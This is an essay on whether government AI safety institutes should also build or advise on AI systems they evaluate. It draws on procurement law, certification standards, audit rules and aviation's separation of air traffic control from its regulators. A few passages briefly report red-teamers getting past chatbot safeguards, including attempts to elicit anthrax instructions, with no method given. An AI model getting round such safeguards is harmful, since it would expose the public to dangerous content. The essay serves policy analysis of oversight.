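# Should public AI safety institutes both build AI systems and evaluate them?

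## What public AI safety institutes do and what building means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. It works mostly on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents, which a few companies train. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan opened one in February 2024. By autumn 2024, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union had similar bodies.

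Public AI safety institutes do more than test AI systems. Some write testing software for others, some advise companies on fixing weak safeguards, and some belong to an organisation or ministry with its own AI projects. Governments have faced this mix of making and examining before, in aviation, nuclear power and drug licensing, and in several cases they separated the two roles. Whether they should do the same for AI depends a good deal on what an institute builds and what its test results are used to decide.

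### The first institutes

The British institute began as a taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its chair recalled in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science ministry employed one AI researcher when he started work that June. By May 2024 he had more than 30 technical researchers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI stands for both names.

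*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set the new body's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to run evaluations, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Ministers gave it the evaluations and safety research previously done by the taskforce, while the department kept the taskforce's work on finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. Both kinds of work remained under the same Secretary of State.

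The U.S. Department of Commerce placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and provide environments where researchers could evaluate them. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its duties include conducting unclassified evaluations of national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The second duty comes close to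 a promotional mandate, meaning a duty to help an industry or technology grow.

Japan narrowed its plans for an AI safety institute before they took effect. The Prime Minister's early scheme had the institute acting as an accreditation body for AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) does not list accreditation among the institute's duties, which are to study evaluation standards and methods and work with foreign counterparts. The institute's own presentation, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), includes a task to support thinking about what certification and accreditation should look like. It also describes the institute as "not an R&D organization". The institute's secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to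 the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical units inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to hand over a model or to hold one back. The EU's AI Office started at about the same time but differs from them because it regulates the whole European market. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of power had helped the first wave because it spared small expert teams much bureaucracy and political trouble. They also reported that critics worried that closeness to industry, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial.

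### What follows from a test result

People use "testing" for several activities, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens once the result is in.

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists the main techniques. Testers put sets of questions to a model and score the answers. They compare what a would-be attacker could do using the model with what they could do using a web search. They also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and see how much of a long task it can complete alone. These tests produce research findings. For example, UK AISI's researchers found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of models between 2021 and 2023, a useful result that did not oblige anyone to act.

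Red-teaming is the part of evaluation in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a government building in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. In UK AISI's first such exercises, in 2023, basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. The developer learns from such results where the safeguards are weak and decides what to do about it.

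A developer may also release a model despite the problems an institute finds. In a June 2026 House of Lords exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their launch, and complained that Anthropic had released them "regardless". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

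Such a power would have an institute grant permission rather than issue warnings, which would make it a certifier. Certification is a formal statement that a model meets a requirement, and someone's right to sell the model, or the public's trust in it, depends on that statement. UK AISI has disclaimed this role from the start. Its founding paper defined evaluations as something other than a pass/fail test. In its 2024 statement on evaluations, the institute wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", gave no warranty that its feedback to companies is accurate, and left responsibility for release decisions with the companies.

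Lack of legal power is only part of the explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, described the science as "too nascent" to support confident assurances that a system is safe. A tester who fails to bring out a dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, and the institute admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests found the limit of what a model can do.

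An institute can attract some of the public trust that goes with certification without issuing certificates, because outsiders do not always distinguish evaluation from certification. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* warns companies that buy AI services not to substitute government testing for their own checks, which suggests that some do. In the United States, NIST lists an agreement under which its centre will support evaluation when federal agencies procure AI, so its findings could affect purchases. *Safety first?*, a May 2024 critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that the voluntary arrangement was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe, and that the remedy should include statutory powers.

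### Four kinds of building

"Building" can mean at least four activities, which differ in how much they leave an institute evaluating its own work.

**Tests and tools.** In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source software library for evaluating AI models. Testers use it to give a model tasks, provide any tools the tasks require, and grade its responses. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as its intended users. The institute also built its own agents, meaning software that lets a model plan and act over many steps, and reported that month that it had placed in the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Strong agents are useful for testing because a weak one makes the model inside it look less capable than it is.

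Building evaluation tools seems to create little conflict of interest. Somebody has to make them, and a company's model gains nothing from being tested by the same institute that wrote the test. The institute does have some stake in believing that its tests are good. Open code lets outsiders check the software, but only up to a point, because UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them.

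**Safeguards and advice for a company's model.** In April 2026, a minister told Parliament that UK AISI works with AI companies "to assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations" and had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026). The government's page for the UK AI Security Institute now says that the institute develops mitigations as well as testing them.

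An institute that helps a company fix its AI system may end up reviewing its own work. Suppose the institute's testers find a way past a company's filter and propose a repair, the company adopts it, and six months later the next model arrives for testing with the repair inside. The institute is now partly measuring whether its own advice was good, and a bad result would embarrass it as well as the company. The October 2024 post lists two benefits of outside evaluation, freedom from conflicts of interest and service as a "constructive partner" to developers. Both are real benefits, but they can conflict. How much they conflict probably depends on how detailed the help is. Any honest examiner would report that a certain attack gets through, but an examiner who designs the filter that blocks it is helping to build the system.

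**Research models.** An institute may train or modify a model purely to study a risk. The nearest British example is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. UK AISI lists it among its methods for finding out what a determined user could get from a model, for instance by training the model on questions and answers from the field under test. A model that has practised on the test tasks will score too well, so the institute keeps the training and test tasks separate, which is standard practice in machine learning.

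Nobody sells the resulting model, so the institute has no commercial reason to want it to look safe. If anything, its researchers may be tempted to conclude that the model is dangerous, since people who set out to demonstrate a danger generally want to find it.

**Models meant for public or commercial use.** A body that evaluates models and also trains one for citizens or customers has a clear conflict of interest, because it wants its own model to pass and may not mind if a competitor's does badly. None of the founding documents of the three first-wave institutes assigns them to build such models. Where the conflict arises, it tends to come from the organisations around an institute.

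### Who does the building

An institute normally sits inside a host agency or laboratory, which is under a ministry. The institute, its host or the ministry may build AI systems. South Korea's institute, for example, sits inside a state research organisation that develops its own AI models.

Japan's institute says it does no research and development, but the Digital Agency, one of the two authorities over the institute's host, runs a generative AI service called Genai. In May 2026 the agency opened a trial of Genai covering about 180,000 government employees, according to AiSeek's *Japan to launch major trial of Genai AI platform* (2026). Genai is an imperfect example because it is a service for using AI, not a model that the agency trained, but the agency will still want to protect Genai's reputation. By August 2025, 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations were taking part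 in the institute, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), so one of them could well be building AI systems.

In Britain the builder, if there is one, is the government as a whole. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in July 2026 that the government was taking steps to develop "our sovereign capability" in AI. In the same answer, the minister praised UK AISI for keeping ministers informed about what models can do. UK AISI has since 2023 moved to the Cabinet Office from the science ministry, which had kept the task of strengthening British AI that year. The move puts some distance between the testers and one promoter of British AI, although both still answer to the same government.

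A tester who works several levels below a minister with a favourite national AI project should have a weaker stake in it, since the tester has built nothing and may never be asked to examine it. But the minister still controls funding and appointments, which becomes a serious concern if the institute has to evaluate the national model or its foreign rivals.

### The question

Whether building conflicts with evaluating depends on both what an institute builds and how much weight its evaluations carry. An institute that writes test software and publishes its findings is much like any scientific laboratory, but one that certified its own ministry's chatbot for public use would have a conflict of interest. UK AISI is somewhere between, since it advises companies on their safeguards and then issues warnings about the same companies' models. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is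 a problem.

So the question is this. Should a public body whose evaluations of advanced AI models inform the public, or decide what may be released, also make safeguards for those models or develop models for use, whether by its own hand or through its host or ministry? The case for answering no is the separation argument, which has four premises:

1. A body that builds has a stake in the results of its evaluations.
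2. That stake distorts the results, or the trust that people place in them.
3. Walls inside the body, such as separate teams with separate managers, do not cure this.
4. Separation costs less than it gains.

**Thus:** different bodies should do the building and the evaluating.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for a particular kind of building by a particular body. The argument may be sound for a state-owned chatbot but not for Inspect.

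## The conflicts that arise when one body builds and evaluates

Premise 1 of the separation argument is that a body that builds AI systems has a stake in the results of its evaluations, meaning any reason to prefer one result to another before testing starts. Money is the obvious reason, but officials who have promised a minister a working chatbot also have a stake, as do the engineers who spent two years on it. Even honest staff can have a stake, because it comes from their position. The premise would fail for a builder who gained as much from a bad result as from a good one. A research team that builds a safeguard to learn how attackers break it is close to this case.

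Premise 2 is that the stake distorts the results or reduces people's trust in them. The results are distorted if they differ from what a disinterested tester with the same skill and budget would have reported. Trust can fall even when every result is right. A company that suspects the tester may hold back its best model, and a foreign government may discount a favourable report. Loss of trust is easier to establish than distortion, but it calls for some caution because a competitor can damage trust in an honest institute just by alleging a conflict.

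Premise 3 is that internal barriers do not solve the problem. The usual barrier is functional separation, meaning different units with separate staff and reporting lines inside one organisation. Supporters of separation argue for organisational separation, meaning separate legal bodies with their own heads and budgets. Functional separation can stop a builder from editing a tester's report, but both still work for the same director, who decides on promotions and budgets and has to defend the whole organisation in public. Supporters of separation and people who would accept a mixed body with good internal rules disagree about whether this matters much in practice.

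Premise 4 is that the benefits of having two separate bodies outweigh the drawbacks. Two bodies need two sets of scarce engineers, and an evaluator that has never built anything may be a worse evaluator. The benefit depends on how much distortion would remain if a single body separated the two functions internally. If internal separation removed nine-tenths of the distortion, creating a second body would bring all of these drawbacks to remove the last tenth.

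### Three conflicts from procurement law

American procurement law addresses this kind of conflict because the federal government often buys advice from companies that also want to sell it equipment. *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, has two underlying principles, which are to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and to prevent unfair competitive advantage. The rules bind contractors, so they would not apply to a government institute that trained its own model. They do cover nonprofit organisations, including those created largely with government money, which suggests that the drafters did not think a conflict required a profit motive.

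The government's 2025 overhaul of the FAR barely changed this subpart. The main change was from "shall" to "must", according to *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's comparison of the old and new texts. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published a formal proposal covering Part 9 in September 2026 and gave no date for a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

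Lawyers sort these conflicts into three types: impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. Subpart 9.5 does not use these names. A DoD notice on defence purchasing traces the types to a 1995 decision on a disputed contract, *Aetna Government Health Plans*. Congress wrote the names into a statute in 2022, after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, as Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* recounts. Three agencies proposed official definitions in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The overhaul did not adopt them, and Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025) reports that the council left them to a separate rulemaking. The definitions are still only a proposal, but they are clear and fit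 AI institutes well.

Under the proposed definition, a contractor has an **impaired objectivity** conflict when it has financial or other interests, or an incentive, that might lead it to give the government less than impartial advice. The existing rule on evaluation services covers the clearest case by barring agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity".

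An AI institute would have a conflict of interest if it graded its own model. For example, a state laboratory might train a chatbot for civil servants and have its evaluation team test it alongside two commercial models. The team would have a reason to be lenient with the laboratory's chatbot and harsh with the other two, and either bias would mislead the department choosing among them. A milder form of this conflict is self-review, in which an institute judges work it made or helped to make, such as a filter it suggested to a company.

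Subpart 9.5 also gives an example of how far such a conflict extends. A company that directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant may not supply turbines or drive shafts for it, but may supply the same submarine's navigation equipment. By the same reasoning, an institute that designed a company's filter for questions about biological weapons would have a conflict when it tested the filter, and a much smaller one when it measured how well the model finds flaws in software. A government could then ask someone else to test the filter and leave the rest of the work with the institute, which would be much cheaper than splitting the institute in two.

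The **biased ground rules** conflict arises when a contractor influences the requirements or selection criteria for a contract it might later want. In one example in Subpart 9.5, a company defines the performance characteristics that an agency will require of rocket fuels. The agency then uses those characteristics to choose a supplier, and the company is not allowed to compete. The Federal Register proposal describes the worry as the contractor skewing a future competition "whether intentionally or not".

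An AI institute faces a similar conflict when it writes the standard that its own model must meet. Suppose its engineers have spent a year teaching the model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions and have hardly looked at what it does when it runs unattended for several hours. When they draft a safety standard, they will probably have many good ideas about chemistry and few about long unattended tasks. They would write the standard in good faith from what they know, and their own model would do well on it.

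Procurement law makes a large exception here. A company that develops a new system may also produce it, even if it helped to write the specification, because agencies normally choose developers for having done the most advanced work in the field. Subpart 9.5 treats the resulting advantage as unavoidable and therefore not unfair. An AI institute could make the same argument, since few people know how to write a good test for a frontier model and many of them learned by building such models. The argument holds for competition between suppliers, but it does less to reassure members of the public who want to know whether the standard leaves something out. Subpart 9.5 also lets a contractor supply a system if more than one contractor helped to prepare the work statement. This exception applies better to AI institutes, because an institute that drafted its standard with several outside bodies would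 have less room to favour its own model.

A contractor has a conflict of interest from **unequal access to information** when it holds government information that its competitors lack and that could help it win a contract. Subpart 9.5 also covers secrets that belong to other companies. In its example, an agency hires a company to study the use of lasers in communications and asks other firms to share their research with that company. The company must sign agreements to protect what it learns and may not use it to supply lasers to the government.

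AI safety institutes see information that would be useful to a developer's competitors, including unreleased models and the ways their safeguards fail. An institute that only tests has little use for this information beyond testing. But if an institute's host laboratory is training a competing model, the information has commercial value to the laboratory, and the companies know this. They can respond by showing the institute less, because most institutes have no power to demand access to a model. The evaluations then get worse, even if nobody misuses the information.

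Internal walls also handle unequal access better than they handle the other conflicts. In the 2025 proposal, the agencies defined the term "firewall" (a barrier between groups of staff) because they regarded it as an important remedy for unequal access. A firewall keeps documents from passing between the groups. It does much less for impaired objectivity, because the testers can know whose model they are testing without seeing any of the builders' documents. So premise 3 looks weak for unequal access but stronger for impaired objectivity.

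None of the three conflicts always disqualifies a contractor. An agency head can waive the rules in writing. Under the 2025 proposal, a contracting officer could also accept the risk of impaired objectivity if it was manageable and the benefit of using that contractor outweighed it. The proposal would require a finding of conflict to rest on hard facts rather than "innuendo and supposition".

### The promotional mandate

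A fourth type of conflict arises when an evaluator also has a mandate to promote an industry. Procurement lawyers have no name for it because contractors have no legal duty to make an industry grow. A government body can have such a duty, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did for nuclear power until Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s. CAISSI, the American institute formerly called CAISI, comes close because it has a duty to guard American technology against foreign regulation.

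A body with a mandate to promote the AI industry has a stake in good evaluation results even if it builds no AI systems. Its minister and legislature will judge it partly by how the industry is doing, so a report that a leading national model is dangerous counts against it. Moving the staff who build systems to a separate body would not remove that stake. If the argument for separation is meant to cover promotion as well as building, it has to call for moving the duty to promote too.

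### Corruption and capture

People often discuss these four conflicts together with corruption and capture by industry, which are different problems. Corruption requires someone to do wrong, for instance by taking money to change a test result. Capture requires an outside industry that a regulator oversees and comes to serve, perhaps because the regulator's staff hope to work for the companies or depend on them for information. The critics Araujo and colleagues reported, who thought institutes were too close to companies, were worried about capture.

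All four conflicts can exist in an institute without any bribery or lobbying. A state laboratory that tests its own chatbot has a conflict from the start, regardless of how its staff behave. Police and auditors deal with corruption, and rules on job moves and gifts may slow capture, but these measures would not change the laboratory's stake in its own chatbot. Conversely, a government could completely separate its evaluators from its builders and still find ten years later that the evaluators had been captured.

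### Where existing rules draw the line

Rule-makers in other fields have decided when a body that builds or advises may also evaluate. The rules below do not bind an AI safety institute that only publishes findings, but they give some idea of what would follow if an institute began to certify AI systems.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products. Under its 2012 edition, a certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, and may not offer its clients consultancy. The ban covers the whole legal entity, so a certifier cannot avoid it by moving its consultants to another department. A separate company in the same group may do the consulting if its staff take no part in the certifier's management or decisions, and the certifier's managers and decision-makers take no part in the consulting. The drafters therefore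 accepted premise 3 for departments but not for sister companies.

Certifiers may still explain their findings and clarify what a requirement means. Much of what UK AISI does for companies would be allowed under that rule, because telling a developer that a certain attack gets through is explaining a finding. Suggesting mitigations is closer to consultancy, and designing them with the developer would almost certainly count as consultancy. UK AISI doesn't certify anything, so it is free to do all of this. If Parliament gave it the power to block a launch, it would probably have to give up some of its advisory work or depart from what certifiers elsewhere do.

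Inspection has a more permissive standard. ISO/IEC 17020, in its 2012 edition, sorts inspection bodies into types according to their independence:

- **Type A** bodies have no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the items they inspect, and do not belong to a legal entity that does.
- **Type B** bodies are a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does such things, and inspect only for that organisation.
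- **Type C** bodies belong to an organisation that does such things and may inspect for outsiders as well, as long as safeguards keep the two kinds of work apart.

A state laboratory that trained its own model and tested other people's would resemble a type C body. The standard allows this. Customers can tell which type of inspector they are using, and a regulator can require type A where the stakes are high. A type A body may not be linked to a builder through a common owner or a common higher level of management, unless the link cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. An institute whose minister also sponsors a national model would have trouble meeting that condition, even if it were a separate legal entity with its own building.

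The American rule on auditors deals with self-review. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that its auditor had been earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from providing certain services to a listed company while it audits that company's accounts. The list includes bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. An auditor who designed the system that produces the figures would be checking its own work when it checked the figures. The bar applies to the firm as a whole, so a wall between the consultants and the auditors is no defence. (Companies went on paying their own auditors, an arrangement that researchers later tested with pollution auditors in India by changing who paid.)

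An accounting firm may design systems for any company that it does not audit. The rule works because there are several large accounting firms, so a company can hire one to build and another to check. An AI institute usually has no counterpart that could do the checking. If UK AISI helps one company with its safeguards, there is no second British institute to test that company's next model, and every leading developer is likely to go to the same institute. A government that wanted to copy the audit rule would first have to create or license another tester.

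Article 31 of the EU's AI Act is the most relevant of these rules. It covers notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and the company's competitors. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any other activity that might conflict with their independence of judgment, particularly consultancy. This is stricter than the audit rule because it also bars an assessor from building high-risk systems for companies it does not assess.

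Two features of the Act limit what anyone can infer from Article 31. The article applies to high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems, and not to the general-purpose models that AI safety institutes mostly test. The Act also lets providers of most high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so European lawmakers tolerated self-review by providers but were strict about it in bodies that present themselves as independent third parties.

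American procurement law addresses a similar conflict in the last example in Subpart 9.5, in which a contractor helps a regulator develop a system for evaluating licence applications and then helps process them. The contractor may not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. An institute would be doing what the example forbids if its tests determined which models could be sold and it also advised the companies applying to sell them.

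These rules are mostly consistent with the separation argument where a certificate or licence depends on the result, and are less strict where the result is only information. This pattern is some evidence for premises 1 and 3, but it is weaker than it looks, because rule-makers often act after a scandal and copy one another, and a widespread rule can rest on a shared intuition that nobody has tested.

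### An invented example

A small calculation shows how a stake could make evaluations worse without anyone behaving badly. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 models are tested and 100 of them are dangerous. A neutral tester catches 90 of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the 900 safe ones. A tester with a stake in the results uses much the same test but requires stronger evidence before failing a model. It catches 60 of the dangerous models and wrongly fails only 2% of the safe ones.

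| | Neutral tester | Tester with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous models passed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe models wrongly failed | 90 | 18 |
| Safe models passed | 810 | 882 |
| All models passed | 820 | 922 |
| Dangerous share of passed models | 1.2% | 4.3% |

About 1.2% of the models that the neutral tester passed are dangerous (10 out of 820), compared with about 4.3% of those that the other tester passed (40 out of 922).

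A team can produce the right-hand column without lying, because testing a model involves many small decisions that could reasonably go either way. For example, if a red-teamer gets a half-useful answer about a toxin on three attempts out of 200, someone has to decide whether that is a failure. Someone also has to decide whether to spend another week testing a model that has behaved well so far. The team will look for a bug in the test when a bad result looks odd, but may not when a good one does. If a team that helped build the model resolves each of these doubts slightly in its favour, the threshold becomes softer even though the team can defend each decision.

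The team could even claim to be the more accurate tester, because it makes 58 mistakes in 1,000 (40 dangerous models passed and 18 safe ones failed), while the neutral tester makes 100. But the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful, and they harm different people. Moving to the softer threshold saves 72 safe models from wrongly failing and lets through 30 more dangerous ones. That is an improvement only if passing a dangerous model is less than 2.4 times as bad as failing a safe one. A builder can easily come to believe this, because it suffers when its own safe model fails, while the public suffers most of the harm when a dangerous model passes.

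Outsiders cannot detect the softer threshold from the pass rate alone, because the pass rate depends on the models as well as the tester. A pass rate of 92% might reflect a lenient tester or safer models. If 276 of the 1,000 models were dangerous instead of 100, the tester with a stake would pass 820, the same number the neutral tester did. The published pass rate would still be 82%, but about 110 of the 820 models that passed, or 13%, would be dangerous.

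If both testers evaluated the same models, outsiders could tell that one was more lenient, but not which had the better threshold. The more lenient tester could fairly object that the other fails too many safe models. Real numbers are also much smaller than those in the example. UK AISI had tested a little over 30 models by April 2026. It does not pass or fail them, but it still has to decide which findings to call serious. At the invented rates, three models in 30 would be dangerous, and on average the neutral tester would miss 0.3 of them and the tester with a stake would miss 1.2. Chance could easily hide that difference for years. Outsiders would learn more by giving the institute a few models in which they had planted a danger, because they would already know the right answer.

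## How aviation split air traffic services from safety oversight

Governments used to run air traffic control themselves, and the department that employed the controllers usually regulated them too. Safety inspectors were independent of the airlines, whose aircraft they could ground, but they had the same employer as the controllers.

The conflict is mostly about capacity. A runway can take more landings an hour if controllers leave less space between aircraft, and airlines, passengers and ministers all want more landings. Too little space is dangerous, but nobody can say exactly how much is too little. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* quotes the aviation safety researcher Clinton Oster and his co-author John Strong, who argue that this trade-off would be just as hard if a separate body regulated air traffic. But the argument would then take place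 between two organisations, where outsiders could follow it.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still provides air traffic services and oversees safety. According to the Reason Foundation, it is the only agency in the Department of Transportation that both regulates and operates a mode of transport. Until 1996, it also had a mandate to encourage air commerce.

The foundation's author has argued since 1982 for moving American controllers into a private corporation, so his examples come from an advocate, but they are the right kind of evidence because they compare how one regulator treated outsiders and its own staff. In 2009, the FAA immediately suspended the licences of two Northwest Airlines pilots who flew past their destination, Minneapolis. Its controllers had taken more than an hour to alert the air defence command, instead of the required ten minutes, and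 he found no record of any action against them. The FAA also began revising its rules on pilot fatigue after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009. It made no similar effort for controllers after a 2006 crash in Kentucky, although by his account crash investigators found that controller fatigue was a factor.

Both comparisons could have innocent explanations. Flying past the destination is arguably worse than reporting it late, and fatigue may have mattered more at Buffalo. Two pairs of cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show what a softer threshold would look like if there were one.

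### What the international rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, recommended in 2001 that states put safety regulation and services such as air traffic control in separate organisations. Many states did not yet have an air traffic regulator. In 2003 Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, told an ICAO conference in its working paper *ATM Safety Regulatory Oversight* that safety regulation was well established for airlines and aircraft but generally new in air traffic management. The paper described states setting up regulators where none had existed, and noted that new EU rules would separate regulation from service provision "at least at the functional level", which is weaker than requiring separate organisations.

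So separation often meant creating a regulator as well as making it independent. Any later gain in safety might have come just from having inspectors, and a government could have hired inspectors and kept them in the ministry.

ICAO's later guidance, the non-binding *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017), is more exact about what counts as separate. It advises that a regulator and a service provider should not overlap in structure, responsibility or function, and should not report to the same higher-level management. The one exception is that a state may keep both under the same management, but only if it can demonstrate that functional separation has "robust checks and balances" and leaves no possibility of a conflict of interest, even when the regulator takes enforcement action.

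Some states have too few qualified inspectors, a shortage AI institutes would recognise, so they borrow staff from the air traffic service to inspect that same service. ICAO advises against this because the supervision is no longer independent, but it accepts that borrowed staff may help with some inspections if the regulator controls their work. It adds that the arrangement generally saves money for both sides.

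The EU's current rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803* (2024), requires each member state to have a supervisory authority that is independent of air traffic providers in its organisation, hierarchy and decisions. Providers must have no power over the authority's budget. The regulation entered into force on 1 December 2024, according to EUbusiness' *Updated Single European Sky regulation enters into force* (2024).

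The supervisory authority and the service provider can still belong to the same ministry. A government that has not made them separate legal bodies must tell the European Commission how it keeps the authority independent, and must document that the arrangement is effective. When both are in the same administration, the authority may not take instructions about its supervisory work from any level that controls the provider. This rule is stricter than requiring separate teams with separate managers, because it also bars such instructions from a boss the two share.

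The authority created by this regulation mainly supervises providers' finances, ownership, charges and performance. An earlier regulation assigns technical safety oversight to a "national competent authority", although a country may merge the two authorities.

Neither ICAO nor the EU goes as far as premise 3 of the separation argument, which holds that separating the functions inside one body does not remove the conflict. Both are suspicious of internal separation but let a government prove that it works. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic providers, is less strict. Its *Guide to Separation of Service Provision and Regulation* suggests that functional separation may be enough if the main aim is to improve safety by removing the conflict, and recommends a more business-like body if the aim is to cut costs. Providers tend to gain freedom when they leave government, so their own association's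 admission that safety may not require leaving deserves some weight. CANSO still insists on fully separate budgets, even for functional separation.

### Separate bodies, separate offices and a single authority

Canada, Britain and Australia put air traffic control and safety oversight in separate organisations. Nav Canada, a nonprofit corporation funded by users' fees, has run Canadian air traffic control since 1996. Transport Canada, a government department, sets the safety requirements, audits the company and licenses its controllers. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Commercial Air Navigation Services Aim to Combine Operational Efficiency With Safety* (2005) summarises a 2005 review of Nav Canada and four other providers by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. All five providers had an independent safety regulator. In Britain, for example,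 the Civil Aviation Authority had limited controllers' working hours, and NATS, the company that employed most of them, had to report any breach to the authority. The FAA allegedly neglected this kind of rule for its own controllers after the Kentucky crash.

About 70 countries now have a self-supporting air traffic provider regulated at arm's length, and another 30 get their services from multi-country organisations, according to CANSO data that the Reason Foundation cites.

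The FAA has functional separation, meaning that separate units within the agency provide air traffic services and oversee their safety. Its controllers work in the Air Traffic Organization, and the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service oversees them. The two units have had separate managers, but both ultimately report to the FAA Administrator, who is accountable for delays as well as crashes.

Other governments may distrust a body that both regulates aviation and provides air traffic services, and may ban the airlines it certifies. The Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal has both roles. In December 2013, after ICAO raised concerns about Nepal's oversight, the EU put the country on its Air Safety List, which bars every airline the authority certifies from European airspace. ICAO withdrew its most serious safety concern in 2017, but the EU kept the ban and has made separating the two roles a key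 demand, according to Everest Chronicle's *EU backs Nepal's aviation safety reforms as blacklist review looms*.

Nepal's authority first adopted a regulation that separated its two roles functionally. The EU Delegation to Nepal (2022) described this as progress while confirming that the country would stay on the list. Bills to split the authority into two bodies have fared much worse. The Kathmandu Post's *15 ministers, 15 years later, Nepal's aviation overhaul remains grounded* (2026) reports that governments introduced such bills, withdrew them and introduced them again. A former lawmaker alleged in 2024 that an "invisible hand" was blocking them. Employee unions opposed the split, and critics accused the authority's own leaders of obstructing it, according to New Business Age's *Will the EU Lift its Ban on Nepali Airlines*.

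In 2026 Nepal's finance minister promised to complete the split by mid-January 2027. Two bills reached the lower house on 2 October, hours before the parliamentary session ended, as The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's EU air safety delisting plan at risk as aviation bills stall* (2026) reported. The tourism minister went to Brussels on 11 November to explain Nepal's plans. On 4 December Nepal was still on the EU's air safety list and the bills had not passed, according to Peoples' Review's *Nepal steps up diplomatic, legal efforts to exit EU flight ban* (2026). The minister said the ban was hurting tourism and had raised insurance costs for visitors.

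The ban can't be blamed entirely on the authority's structure. The EU list covers 154 airlines after the June 2026 update, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026), and a country gets onto it for poor oversight, which can have many causes. The EU also accepts functional separation from its own members if they can show that it works. Nepal's experience therefore bears mostly on trust, the second half of premise 2. Internal separation did not persuade the outsiders whose opinion mattered, so no Nepali airline could fly to Europe, however safe it was. Nepal's experience also bears on premise 4, because a mixed body's staff and managers can make splitting it very slow and expensive.

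### What happened to safety

The 2005 GAO review is the best-known attempt to find out whether air traffic control became less safe when governments stopped running it. The figures it cited all went in the right direction:

| Provider | What it counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS (Germany) | Incidents in which aircraft came too close | 23 in 1995 | 8 in 2003 |
| NATS (Britain) | The riskiest such incidents | 9 in 2001 | 1 in 2004 |
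| Nav Canada | Losses of required spacing per 100,000 aircraft movements | 0.96 in 1999–2000 | 0.79 in 2003–2004 |

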